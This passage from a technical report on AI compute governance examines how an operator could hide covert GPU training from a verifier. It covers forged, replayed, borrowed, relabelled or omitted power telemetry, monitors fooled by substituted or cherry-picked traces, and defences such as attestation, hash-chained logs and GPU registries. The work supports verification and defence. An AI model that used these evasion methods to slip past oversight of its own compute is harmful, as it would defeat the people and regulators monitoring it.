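| Replayed | Real readings from an earlier time | Freshness: the readings describe this interval | Its readings come from the interval in question |
| Borrowed from another GPU | Real readings from a different device | Identity: the readings describe this GPU | Its readings come from the right GPU |
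| Relabelled | Real readings with a false account of the job | Link to the workload: the readings belong to the declared job | The tenant reshapes the computation to fit a false account |
| Omitted | Nothing for some GPUs or some hours | Completeness: all the expected readings arrived | All its readings arrive |
| Judged by an altered monitor | A verdict from a changed program, threshold or set of examples | Integrity of the judgement: the agreed monitor reached this verdict | The agreed monitor judges it and makes a mistake |

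An operator can combine these kinds of tampering. For instance, it could omit one GPU's readings and fill the gap with readings from another. A remedy for one kind may not work against another. A signature from a key inside the GPU can expose readings taken from a different GPU, but an old reading from the right GPU would also carry a valid signature.

Relabelling is the closest to a disguise, because both involve a false declaration. A tenant who disguises training changes the computation so that the readings fit the declaration, whereas an operator who relabels a job leaves the readings unchanged. For example, the operator might declare a training run as further work on an approved model when it is producing a different one. The classifier would correctly identify the run as training, as declared, so the verifier would see nothing wrong.

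A gap in the evidence does not prove tampering, because networks fail and GPUs break. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make failure to cooperate a violation in itself, so the verifier would not have to prove what happened during the gap.

A monitor can also fail even if nobody tampers with its program. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured an H200 GPU's supply current with a probe that the operator could not interfere with. The monitor learned from recordings of the declared work, inference and idling, and raised an alarm when the current differed from those recordings. With good recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise.

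But the verifier has to make those recordings on the operator's own GPU and assume that they contain only declared work. Kimpson tested what would happen if that assumption failed. When training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one run in which training shared the GPU with inference. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have had no warning. Testing the monitor with ordinary, undisguised training would not have exposed the fault either, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of that training.

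An honest mistake is often easier to notice than tampering. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. The verifier could not have used that monitor, but would have known it was broken.

### Why the classifier's accuracy does not carry over

In Rahman and Tajdari's study, the classifier raised an alarm on 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of other windows. Suppose an operator always sends traces of permitted work, whatever its GPUs are really doing. The classifier's input then has no connection with the real workload, so its output has none either:

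chance of an alarm during training = chance of an alarm on a permitted trace = false-alarm rate

Detection falls from 98.9% to about 3.06%, and the remaining alarms are accidental. The classifier detected 42.6% of cases using the hardest disguise it had not seen before. The 3.06% is an average over inference, idling and non-AI work, so the rate would depend on which of these the operator chose to show. The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the record reveals the substitution.

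A better classifier would not help, because it would flag a permitted trace substituted for a training trace only as often as it flagged the same trace from an honest operator. If its developers reduced false alarms to 0.1%, it would catch only 0.1% of the windows in which the operator made that substitution. The verifier could make the classifier more sensitive, but false alarms on honest operators would rise as much as detections.

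The operator could lower detection further by selecting its traces. If it knew which traces had passed before, or had a copy of the classifier, it could send only those that raised no alarm. A record with no alarms might look suspicious, since an honest GPU running inference would produce nearly 90 false alarms a day at the study's error rate. An operator that knew this rate could include enough traces that raise alarms to match it.

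Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a GPU is secretly training. If the readings are genuine, a clean window (one without an alarm) is about 88 times as likely under permitted work (96.94%) as under training (1.1%), so one clean window would reduce the verifier's estimate to about 0.13%. If the operator always substitutes traces of permitted work, a clean window is equally likely in both cases, and the estimate stays at 10% however many clean windows arrive.

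A real verifier would usually be unsure whether the operator was substituting traces. Let q be the chance that an operator hiding training would do so. Let L be the probability of a series of clean windows if the operator reports training honestly, divided by their probability under permitted work. The clean windows then multiply the odds of hidden training by:

q + (1 − q)L

Longer observation can push L towards zero, but it does not change q. If q is 10%, one clean window divides the odds by about 9 instead of 88, and no number of clean windows can divide them by more than 10. A verifier who began with a 10% suspicion could not get it below about 1.1% this way. Beyond that point, longer observation or a better classifier adds almost nothing, and the verifier can become more confident only by finding reasons to trust the readings.

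### Whether both adversaries face the same physical limit

Rahman and Tajdari accept that an operator is harder to monitor than a tenant, but argue that both face the same physical constraint, because the backward pass of training requires extra energy. They therefore expect disguises designed against one kind of monitoring to work reasonably well against the other. If so, a regulator could also learn something about operators from experiments with a tenant's disguises.

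The argument is right about the energy a GPU uses, but it applies to the energy an operator reports only if the operator can neither falsify nor stop the readings. A GPU that draws 640 watts during training does so whoever owns it, but its driver could report 400 watts. Rahman and Tajdari state this condition just before they make the argument, and add that software alone cannot meet it. The hardware would have to provide a protected read path, a signed channel to the verifier, and proof that the monitoring program and its classifier were the approved versions.

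*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp, states that if an operator forges or replays readings, "no amount of classifier hardening can detect it". Rahman and Tajdari also say that an operator without such hardware restrictions could return forged values. They want chips whose telemetry a verifier can trust, while Gargiulo and Kulp tested a probe that would belong to the auditor. The probe would need its own protection against tampering and probably continuous monitoring on site.

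*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the protected read paths and attested monitoring firmware that telemetry would need did not exist as of November 2026. The 98.2% accuracy therefore describes how well a classifier might perform on future hardware, and a regulator could not rely on it as a detection rate against an operator of today's GPUs.

Even if the operator could not falsify readings, it would still have an advantage over the tenant. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much computation an operator could hide from an accurate power meter. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sits and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. From measurements on A100 GPUs, the researchers calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter alone might fail to rule out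 hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

Kimpson and colleagues lowered the bound to 0.059 under much stricter conditions, including the ability to re-run the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage. Trustworthy telemetry would help here because it includes clock speed as well as power. But an operator can also spread hidden work over a whole data centre and choose which legitimate jobs run beside it. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used at most eight GPUs and did not test that.

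If an operator forges a power reading, it may contradict an electricity bill, or an employee may report it. The operator would struggle to explain the false reading as anything other than deceit, whereas a disguised workload that looked unusual might have an innocent explanation. This risk could deter a company that expected an investigation, but it would matter less in a state that controlled the electricity company and could punish the employee.

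An operator who thinks that risk is small would probably forge readings rather than disguise its training. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by between 28% and 69%, whereas sending a false trace need not change the training at all. If a protected read path prevented forgery, research on detecting disguises would help against operators as well as tenants.

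## Tying a measurement to one GPU

Suppose an operator's server holds two GPUs of the same model. GPU A is secretly training and draws 640 watts. GPU B is answering users' questions, as declared, and draws 400 watts. The verifier asks about GPU A and receives a signed record of 400 watts. The signature is genuine, but the number is wrong for GPU A. The host's software may have changed the number before it was signed, or the number may be a true reading from GPU B.

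A signature proves only that someone used a particular key on particular data. The verifier also needs to know that the key belongs to the GPU being measured and that the power reading came from that GPU's sensor. Attestation can already link a key to one GPU. Linking a power reading to the sensor would require a protected read path, which today's GPUs lack.

### How a GPU proves its identity

NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation with the H100's confidential computing mode. It has published few details, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes.

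1. During manufacturing, the chip receives a unique secret key, burned into fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. A certificate for the matching public key identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip begins loading the firmware in stages, and each stage must carry a valid signature before it runs. The GPU then combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware should therefore give a different attestation key. The GPU uses its fused key to sign a certificate for the new one.

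3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its two keys, and the driver supplies three more that lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. A dishonest driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy. It then checks every signature and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

4. The verifier requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions.

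5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. If a record doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A verifier that completes these checks knows that a particular, genuine GPU produced the report while in a known firmware state. Two H100s with identical firmware still have different keys, so GPU B cannot sign as GPU A. The verifier can tell which GPU signed only if it knows which key belongs to each one, for example from a register made when the operator installed the GPUs.

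The verifier looks up reference values for whatever firmware version the GPU reports, so genuine but outdated firmware with a known security flaw could still pass the comparison. A regulator would have to set a minimum version.

### What the report leaves out

None of the 64 records is a measurement of power, temperature or utilization. An operator could let GPU A pass attestation, collect a false reading of 400 watts through the driver a second later, and send both in the same file. The attestation would be true, but nothing would link it to the reading. Repeating the attestation every second would not help, because it would confirm the firmware each time without checking the power reading. The attestation report also doesn't show which program the GPU ran.

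The driver is a particular weakness because most of it runs on the server's main processor (the CPU). The report gives the driver's version, but evidence about the code running on the CPU has to come from the CPU's side.

Confidential computing mode does protect part of the route. The GPU and the driver agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the commands and replies they exchange. Gu and colleagues found that most of the accompanying metadata could still be read and changed, which might let a hostile host repeat, reorder or omit commands. The GPU also hides most of its registers, the small stores through which software reads and controls it. When Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million register locations from the host, all but 0.22% returned zero. About a thousand still returned values, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain what those locations were for.

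The bigger problem for a verifier is that encryption protects a reading only between the GPU and the driver inside a confidential VM. Whoever runs that VM can see and change the reading after the driver decrypts it, and an operator training its own model runs the VM itself.

### Three requirements for trustworthy telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari set out three hardware requirements that their classifier would need to work against an operator.

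The monitoring program must read its counters through a protected path. This could be a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or a route through firmware that has passed a signature check.

Telemetry sent to the verifier must carry a signature from a key held in hardware, so that nobody along the route can substitute readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari include nonces and rate limits at this step to defend against the reuse of old readings.

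The monitoring program must start through secure boot, and the verifier must be able to confirm this through attestation. The check must also cover the classifier and the code that prepares its inputs.

The table shows what could happen to GPU A's 640-watt reading if an operator faced only two of these protections.

| Missing protection | What happens on the operator's side | What the verifier receives |
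|---|---|---|
| Protected read path | The driver tells the approved monitor that GPU A is drawing 400 watts | A validly signed false reading |
| Signed telemetry | The approved monitor reads 640 watts, but someone replaces its message with GPU B's readings | A true reading from the wrong GPU |
| Secure boot of the monitor | The monitor receives 640 watts, but its altered classifier labels all work as inference | A validly signed false verdict |

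How much the verifier needs each protection depends on where the readings are signed. If the GPU's own firmware signed every reading before it left the chip, the verifier could run the classifier on its own computer without trusting any program on the host to report the readings accurately. The monitor would then need attestation mainly if the classifier had to run on site, perhaps because the operator refused to export detailed readings.

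The key also has to belong to the GPU. A security chip on the server's motherboard has a hardware key, but in an eight-GPU server it would use that same key to sign readings from all eight. Software would label each reading with a GPU, so GPU B's 400 watts could still be reported as GPU A's.

Attesting a program on the host is possible but requires large assumptions. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking an ordinary application that exchanges data with a protected one. Secure boot checks the operating system's kernel (its core), the kernel records hashes of important programs, and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) signs the results. The design assumes that an attacker cannot modify the kernel after start-up, and it excludes attacks that exploit flaws in the trusted software. An operator who administers the kernel, has unlimited time and knows of an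 unpatched flaw would have a good chance of breaking that assumption.

Sasaki and colleagues also cite tests of a similar system, Keylime, in which unexpected operating system updates caused machines that had not been tampered with to fail attestation. The same tests found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade detection. A regulator using such a system might have to investigate many false alarms and would still miss some tampering. Putting a small monitor in the GPU's firmware would leave much less software to trust, but NVIDIA would have to build it.

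### From the GPU to the machine that uses it

A GPU's report identifies the GPU but not the server it is plugged into. Suppose a verifier has approved the monitoring software on server 1 and receives a genuine report from a GPU in server 2. Both pieces of evidence are true, but the verifier has not checked the GPU that server 1 is using.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own machine's. Such an attestation passes every check on the GPU's key and firmware because everything in it is true of the GPU that produced it.

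The CPU has to supply the missing link between the measurement and the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode works only with a CPU that has its own confidential mode. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, treats the CPU as the anchor of trust. The CPU can attest the VM's software, including the program that talks to the GPU.

One way to join the two is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this with Intel TDX, Intel's version of the confidential VM. The VM obtains a signed report on its GPUs. It places this report, with details of the server, in a field of the CPU's report reserved for the user's data, and the CPU signs the whole. The field holds only 64 bytes, enough for a hash of something larger. If someone later swapped in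 a different GPU report, it would not match the CPU's signed report.

However, the CPU signs whatever the VM puts in that field. Its signature shows that this VM presented this GPU report, but the verifier must still trust the VM's software to have requested the report from the GPU in its own server. The verifier can do so if the CPU's report shows that the VM is running an approved program that always requests it from that GPU. An operator who could forge the CPU's report could attach any GPU report to it.

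### Joint CPU and GPU reports

Commercial services already attest a confidential VM and its GPUs together. Intel (2026), for example, offers this for VMs with NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs. But result formats vary between services, and the customer has to interpret each one.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for attestation results. It covers Intel-based confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each result contains separate assessments of the CPU, the VM and each GPU, plus an overall status. The authors, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, published the July version as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that can still change.

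It can also contain a claim about whether all these components are provably bound to each other, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". The value should not be "true" for a borrowed GPU report. But the claim is optional, and its definition doesn't specify what proof a checking service needs before it returns "true". A regulator would have to find out how each service decides, and treat "unknown" or a missing claim as a failure, because an operator could otherwise use a service that never checks.

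The overall status also needs careful reading. In the May version of the draft, Kostal and colleagues included a sample result with an overall status of "affirming", even though it lists the CPU platform's security level as out of date and shows that the service found no reference values for two groups of GPU measurements. The sample is only an illustration, and a customer might reasonably accept such a machine, but a treaty inspector might not and would need to read the details.

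Several of the draft's assumptions suit a customer sending secrets to a machine better than a regulator monitoring one. The result describes the machine only at the moment of collection. Kostal and colleagues assume that the machine's components never change afterwards and that no one can add a GPU while it is running. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Training a large model depends on that kind of exchange, so the draft's basic scenario leaves out the machines that matter most for a compute threshold.

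A regulator investigating a cloud company would not want to depend on a result from that company's own checking service. The draft allows the result to include the original signed evidence so that the regulator could repeat the checks itself, but this is also optional.

A cloud provider whose customer controls the driver could use GPU attestation to confirm which GPU it had assigned. According to the draft, a GPU can respond "out of band", through a separate management route, as well as through the VM, so the provider would not have to rely on the customer's software. The attestation result records the purpose of each response so that the two kinds are not confused.

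### Accounting for every GPU in the server

A verifier with a joint report on one VM still can't tell whether it has seen every GPU in the server, let alone the building. According to *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a verifier today has to query each device in a server separately and reconstruct the server from the signed replies, because no single signed report covers the whole machine. The September 2026 paper, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, proposes one.

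In this design, a trusted chip in the server signs a list containing a hash of every device's report. Every report that can carry a nonce must carry the same one. The software that gathers the reports can belong to an untrustworthy party. It cannot forge a report, because each device's signature stays intact and the verifier checks it again.

An operator can leave a GPU out of the collection of reports. If it omitted GPU A from a server with eight GPUs, the verifier would receive seven genuine reports and a valid signature over all seven. The verifier would notice the omission only by comparing the reports with a separate list of what the server should contain. It would need the same list to detect a wrong label, because the operator names the positions in the server. Sun and colleagues say that their signature doesn't prove that the collection is complete or that its labels are right. The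 signature also doesn't prove which physical slot a device occupies, or that nobody is relaying the device's replies from elsewhere.

If the operator wrote the list of GPUs, it would offer little protection against tampering by the operator. The server's manufacturer could supply the list at the time of sale, or inspectors could record each GPU's identity certificate when the operator installed it. Either list would need updating whenever someone replaced a broken GPU, which would probably happen often in a large data centre.

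### GPUs without attestation

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer models, give their users no access to attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested whether a customer could recognize a GPU from tiny differences in the time its processing units take to reach its memory. On one consumer GPU under full load, these times hardly changed over six hours. A classifier given timings from that GPU and a second one matched every set to the right chip.

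The two GPUs were different models, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish identical ones. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that it can, and a data centre with thousands of H100s would be a much harder test. The method protects a customer, who runs the timing program and wants an honest answer, from a provider that swaps or moves the GPU. But an operator hiding its own training would control the program and could submit timings from any GPU it had measured. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can also refuse to run the test.

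### Physical access to the machine

Any check that relies on a CPU's report assumes that the CPU's signing key is still secret. Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical control of a machine can extract its attestation keys. An operator who did this could forge the CPU's side of a joint report and claim that a distant GPU was attached to its server, even if the key fused into the GPU remained safe.

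Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of what its products promise. AMD took the same position and did not plan any mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Several researchers have responded by adding evidence of where a machine is or who manages it. If a customer can confirm that its VM runs in a well-guarded data centre, an outsider cannot pass off a compromised machine at home as one in that data centre.

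Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the CPU's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Someone might try to pass off their own machine by pairing its CPU report with a TPM report from a real data centre. To prevent this, the verifier compares the start-up records in both reports and checks that both contain the same nonce. For a customer that controls a whole server, the design also ties the TPM's signing key to the exact software that started the machine. The researchers built a prototype with Intel processors on Google Cloud. AMD's current processors do not record enough about a running VM for the method to work.

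*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler method that does not need a TPM. Every CPU with these security features has a unique chip ID, which appears in its report or in the manufacturer's certificates. The organization that manages the machine signs a certificate for that ID, and the verifier checks that the two IDs match. An outsider who had extracted a key from another machine would still fail, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the other machine's chip ID. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors. The organization can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers a problem, without waiting for the manufacturer.

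### When the hosting organization is the adversary

Both designs rely on trusting the host. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider will not physically attack its own machines, since the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines from the threat model and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out.

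An operator hiding a training run could satisfy both checks. Under TEE Anchor, it could extract the key from a machine it had certified and forge reports with the right chip ID. The certificate would correctly show that the machine belonged to the operator, but the verifier would already know that. Under Proof of Cloud, the operator would control both the hardware and the certificates for its TPMs. Comparing the two reports would add little if the operator could falsify both.

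The economic argument is also weaker here. A cloud company might gain a lot from an undeclared model, and its customers might never find out or might not care. A state could order its cloud companies to cooperate and protect them from the consequences.

The designs are more useful when the suspect and the host are separate. A company might declare that all its training happens at a large cloud provider while running some of the declared machines in its own warehouse. If the provider is honest, the warehouse machines will have no valid certificate from it. A reseller that falsely claims to rent out a provider's servers would face the same obstacle. Rezabek et al. (2026) point out that in a conventional cloud the hardware provider, the host's manager and the VM's operator are often one entity or bound by contracts. A regulator therefore has to establish that the host is independent of the suspect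 before relying on the host's certificate.

Each design certifies a CPU or its server rather than a GPU, so the verifier would still need a joint report to connect a GPU to it. A regulator could extend the idea by registering GPUs' existing identity certificates alongside the chip IDs of their servers. This would provide the list that Sun and colleagues' design needs, and an operator would have to explain any GPU that appeared in the wrong server or stopped reporting.

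Someone other than the operator could also issue the certificates. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations that keeps a shared register of chip IDs and their locations. Its members may have to see a machine in person before adding it, and a majority must approve the entry. For a treaty, inspectors from both sides could do the same. But a visit shows only where the machine was on that day. The operator could tamper with it after the inspectors left, and the inspectors could not revoke its certificate until they discovered the tampering. They would need seals, cameras or repeated visits to keep the certificate trustworthy.

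## Tying a measurement to a time interval and exposing what is missing

Suppose NVIDIA added a protected read path, so that GPU A could sign its own power readings with a key the host couldn't reach. The operator could no longer change a reading or pass it off as another GPU's. It could still send last week's readings again, leave out the hours in which GPU A was training, or never report GPU A at all. A regulator adding up three months of GPU-hours needs evidence that is:

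- fresh, meaning that it describes the period in question and is not a replay from an earlier one
- continuous, meaning that it covers the whole period
- complete, meaning that it includes every GPU that should report

A nonce only helps show that a measurement is fresh. An operator with 10,000 GPUs could answer a nonce honestly from 9,900 of them at noon every day. The regulator would learn nothing about the other 100 GPUs, or about what the 9,900 were doing at midnight.

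### What nonces and time beacons prove

A time stamp from the host's clock can't show that a report is fresh, because the operator can change the clock. Birkholz and colleagues describe two methods that do not depend on synchronized clocks. One uses a nonce, which *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, applies to certificate requests. The other uses an epoch ID, a marker that a trusted source sends to many devices at once. *Epoch Markers* (2026), another IETF draft, defines such markers.

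Epoch IDs could act as a time beacon for a whole data centre, so the verifier wouldn't have to send separate nonces to thousands of GPUs. If the beacon changes every minute and nobody can predict its next value, a GPU that signs a record containing the 10:00 value must have signed it at 10:00 or later. If the record arrives at 10:02 by the verifier's own clock, the GPU signed it within those two minutes. The GPU's firmware still has to ensure that the reading in the record is as recent as the signature.

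An attestation result describes a machine only at the moment of collection, even if it carries an expiry time, as the format proposed by Kostal and colleagues allows. If a result issued at 09:00 is valid until 17:00, customers may rely on it until then, but it does not show that the machine stayed the same during those hours. The nonce is optional in this format, so a regulator would have to insist on one.

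More frequent attestation would help. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a chip's firmware at random times and requiring a fast answer, so that an operator has little chance to swap the firmware between checks. They note that this may not work in a data centre that has no outside connection for security reasons. They also suggest a hardware counter that goes up on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved firmware, and can never go down. Each reading of the counter would cover all the time since the previous reading.

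### Covering the time between reports

Kimpson recorded a GPU's supply current continuously because an operator could start and stop training within a longer stretch of declared work. One day's recordings included 192 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected 188 of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and the recording cut the other four short. A verifier who watched the same GPU for five seconds every ten minutes would probably have missed most of the episodes.

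Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held across 10,000 GPUs, the verifier would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day.

Occasional checks can catch a long training run if the operator can't predict them. If a GPU spends 10% of its time on hidden training, 50 checks at random moments have a 99.5% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes that the operator can't pause the training when a check begins and that the verifier can recognize training. Baker and colleagues also consider regular checks, which would have to be so frequent that slowing down before each one would be impractical.

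A cumulative counter covers a long interval with very little data. Suppose a GPU's energy counter reads 500.0 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at 09:00 and 505.4 kWh at 18:00, and the GPU signs each reading with a fresh nonce. The verifier can calculate that the GPU used 5.4 kWh in nine hours, an average of 600 watts, even if it received nothing in between. The total doesn't show how power varied during those hours, which a classifier would need to tell training from inference.

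NVML already provides a running total of energy use, but the operator can reset it to zero at any time by reloading the driver. A counter meant as evidence would have to keep its value through restarts and power cuts. Baker and colleagues propose an on-chip counter that can only increase, perhaps using fuses that burn permanently, with enough range that it never runs out.

### A log with one hour missing

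Suppose GPU A writes a signed entry every hour. The entry has a sequence number, the average power, the energy counter's value at the end of the hour, and the hash of the previous entry. (Real hashes are much longer than the two characters shown here.)

| Entry | Hour | Average power (W) | Energy counter (kWh) | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 00:00–01:00 | 400 | 500.40 | 9f | 3a |
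| 42 | 01:00–02:00 | 400 | 500.80 | 3a | c7 |
| 43 | 02:00–03:00 | 640 | 501.44 | c7 | 51 |
| 44 | 03:00–04:00 | 400 | 501.84 | 51 | e8 |
| 45 | 04:00–05:00 | 400 | 502.24 | e8 | 0d |

The operator deletes entry 43 and delivers the rest. The four remaining entries have valid signatures and harmless power readings of 400 watts. But the sequence numbers jump from 42 to 44, and entry 44 contains hash 51 where the verifier expects c7. The energy counter also rises by 1.04 kWh between the ends of entries 42 and 44, and entry 44 accounts for only 0.40 kWh. GPU A must therefore have used the other 0.64 kWh in the missing hour, an average of 640 watts. The verifier knows that an hour is missing and that the GPU was busy during it, but not what the GPU was doing.

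The operator can't hide the deletion by renumbering the entries, because it can't sign the new versions. If it had GPU A's signing key, it could write a new log with no visible gap. Linking the entries by hash gives some protection even then. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) uses a hash chain to record how a model's weights change over time, and proves that altering one record invalidates its hash and every later one. Someone who only needs to check the history can therefore check the latest hash.

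This works only if the verifier already has that hash. An operator with the signing key could recalculate the whole chain and make it internally consistent, but the new chain would not end in 0d, so a verifier who had collected 0d at 05:00 would notice. Collecting one short hash an hour would be much easier than collecting detailed readings, which the operator could keep on site until the verifier asked for them.

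*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) applies hash links to measurements of GPU performance. The archive links every published figure to the observations behind it, 240 in all, and the audit fails if anyone alters a single byte. An auditor needs only the archive, not the GPU or a network connection, which would suit a regulator investigating a data centre that has since replaced its hardware. The auditor can also add later records without invalidating the earlier ones. The audit checks that every record the archive refers to is present, but it can't reveal a measurement that nobody entered.

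Hashes and sequence numbers also don't reveal that entries are missing from the end. If the operator delivered entries 41 and 42 and then stopped, the entries the verifier held would still be consistent. A reporting deadline solves this. If entry 43 is due by 03:10 and has not arrived, the verifier records a gap then, without waiting for entry 44. Baker and colleagues propose another check for signed certificates that describe a chip's workloads. The chip would store a count of the certificates it had produced and sign that count together with the verifier's nonce. If the count were 1,000 and the operator had handed over 998, two would be missing.

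### When nobody records the hour

Suppose that logging on GPU A stops at 02:00 and starts again at 03:00, so the GPU writes no entry for that hour. Its next entry is number 43, covers 03:00–04:00 and correctly contains hash c7. The sequence numbers and hashes are still consistent, because nobody deleted an entry.

The verifier can still see that the times skip an hour. If the energy counter kept running, the verifier can also see 0.64 kWh of use that is not in the log. The counter therefore has to be part of the hardware, so that it keeps running when someone stops the logging program. In Baker and colleagues' similar scheme for compute accounting, each certificate would state how many GPU-hours its workload used. If a GPU was available for 720 hours in a month and its certificates add up to 600, the operator has to explain the other 120 hours, whether it deleted certificates or never created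 them.

If a counter has returned to zero, the verifier can't tell how high it had climbed. The GPU could sign an event each time it starts, stops or resets, and include the counter's value. An orderly shutdown would leave a stop event followed by a start event, whereas a power cut would leave only the start event. If the counter has the same value before and after the interruption, the GPU did no work in between, provided it can't run without the counter.

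For GPUs that are supposed to stay on, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier send a password at start-up, which the GPU would hold in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If the GPU couldn't return the password later, it had probably restarted. They also discuss offline licensing, under which a chip loses some of its functions unless it regularly shares its certificates and receives a confirmation. An operator that stopped reporting could then not keep training at full speed. But a fault in the verifier's systems or a hostile verifier could also halt honest work. In one version, the operator's own chips would issue the confirmations, and the verifier would see every confirmation but could not refuse one.

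Current GPUs offer little of this, so an operator could silence Rahman and Tajdari's classifier by sending it nothing.

A GPU that sends no readings may have failed, be under repair or be training in secret, and readings can go missing even when everyone cooperates. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, for example, 8 of the 1,404 runs produced fewer than five readings, too few to count towards the main accuracy figure. The verifier should therefore record a gap as unknown rather than as a violation or as compliance.

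A database that handles missing data badly can make unknown hours look compliant. If it stores a missing power reading as zero, the GPU looks idle. If it calculates percentages only from the hours reported, a GPU that reported 700 hours of inference in a 720-hour month appears to have spent 100% of its time on inference. The correct figures are 97.2% inference and 2.8% unknown. The record should include the operator's explanation for the missing hours, but a maintenance note written by the operator should not change their status from "unknown" to "compliant". Independent evidence, such as a reading from an outside power meter, could justify that change.

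### Knowing which GPUs should report

A GPU that has never reported leaves no gap in any log. The verifier needs a list of GPUs to check a server's attestations, and this list would reveal the missing GPU if each entry also gave the date of the first expected report. The list should also record disposals. Otherwise, the operator could claim that a GPU that isn't reporting had broken and been scrapped. If the operator does claim this, an inspector might reasonably ask to see the broken GPU.

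Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology way to start a registry, in which inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none left. Other GPUs could also help to reveal an omission. Baker and colleagues suggest that the CPU managing a cluster list every chip taking part in a job and include the list in the job's certificate. If GPU B's certificate listed GPU A as a partner and GPU A had sent nothing, the verifier would know to ask for GPU A's record.

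The registry may also be missing many facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it had searched only for large facilities. A verifier could receive every report it expected from a registered data centre and still know nothing about an undeclared warehouse.

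### How much computation a gap can hide

The amount of computation in a gap depends on how much GPU time is missing and how fast the GPUs could have worked:

hidden operations = GPUs × seconds × missing fraction × peak speed × utilization

Utilization here means the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves, unlike the NVML counter of the same name.

Suppose 10,000 GPUs should report for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, and 1% of the evidence is missing. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilization, the gap could hide:

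10,000 × 7,776,000 × 0.01 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 operations

This is 216,000 GPU-hours, or about 3% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and 0.3% of California's 10^26. The operator could not hide a whole frontier training run in a gap of this size, but could hide a lot of fine-tuning. At 420 billion operations per token, the operator could train a model with 70 billion weights on about 740 billion tokens.

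The result is an upper limit only if the speed and utilization are upper limits too. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the developer has written the software. An H100 can also perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At 90% utilization and the higher speed, the same gap could hide 1.4 × 10^24 operations. If the manufacturer might be helping the operator, the verifier should not rely on the published speed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with one whose performance the verifier knows.

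The table extends the calculation to larger fleets, with the original assumptions of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilization.

| Fleet and period | Operations that a 1% gap could hide | Gap needed to hide 10^25 | Gap needed to hide 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^23 | 32% | More than the fleet could perform |
| 100,000 GPUs, one year | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.8% | 7.9% |
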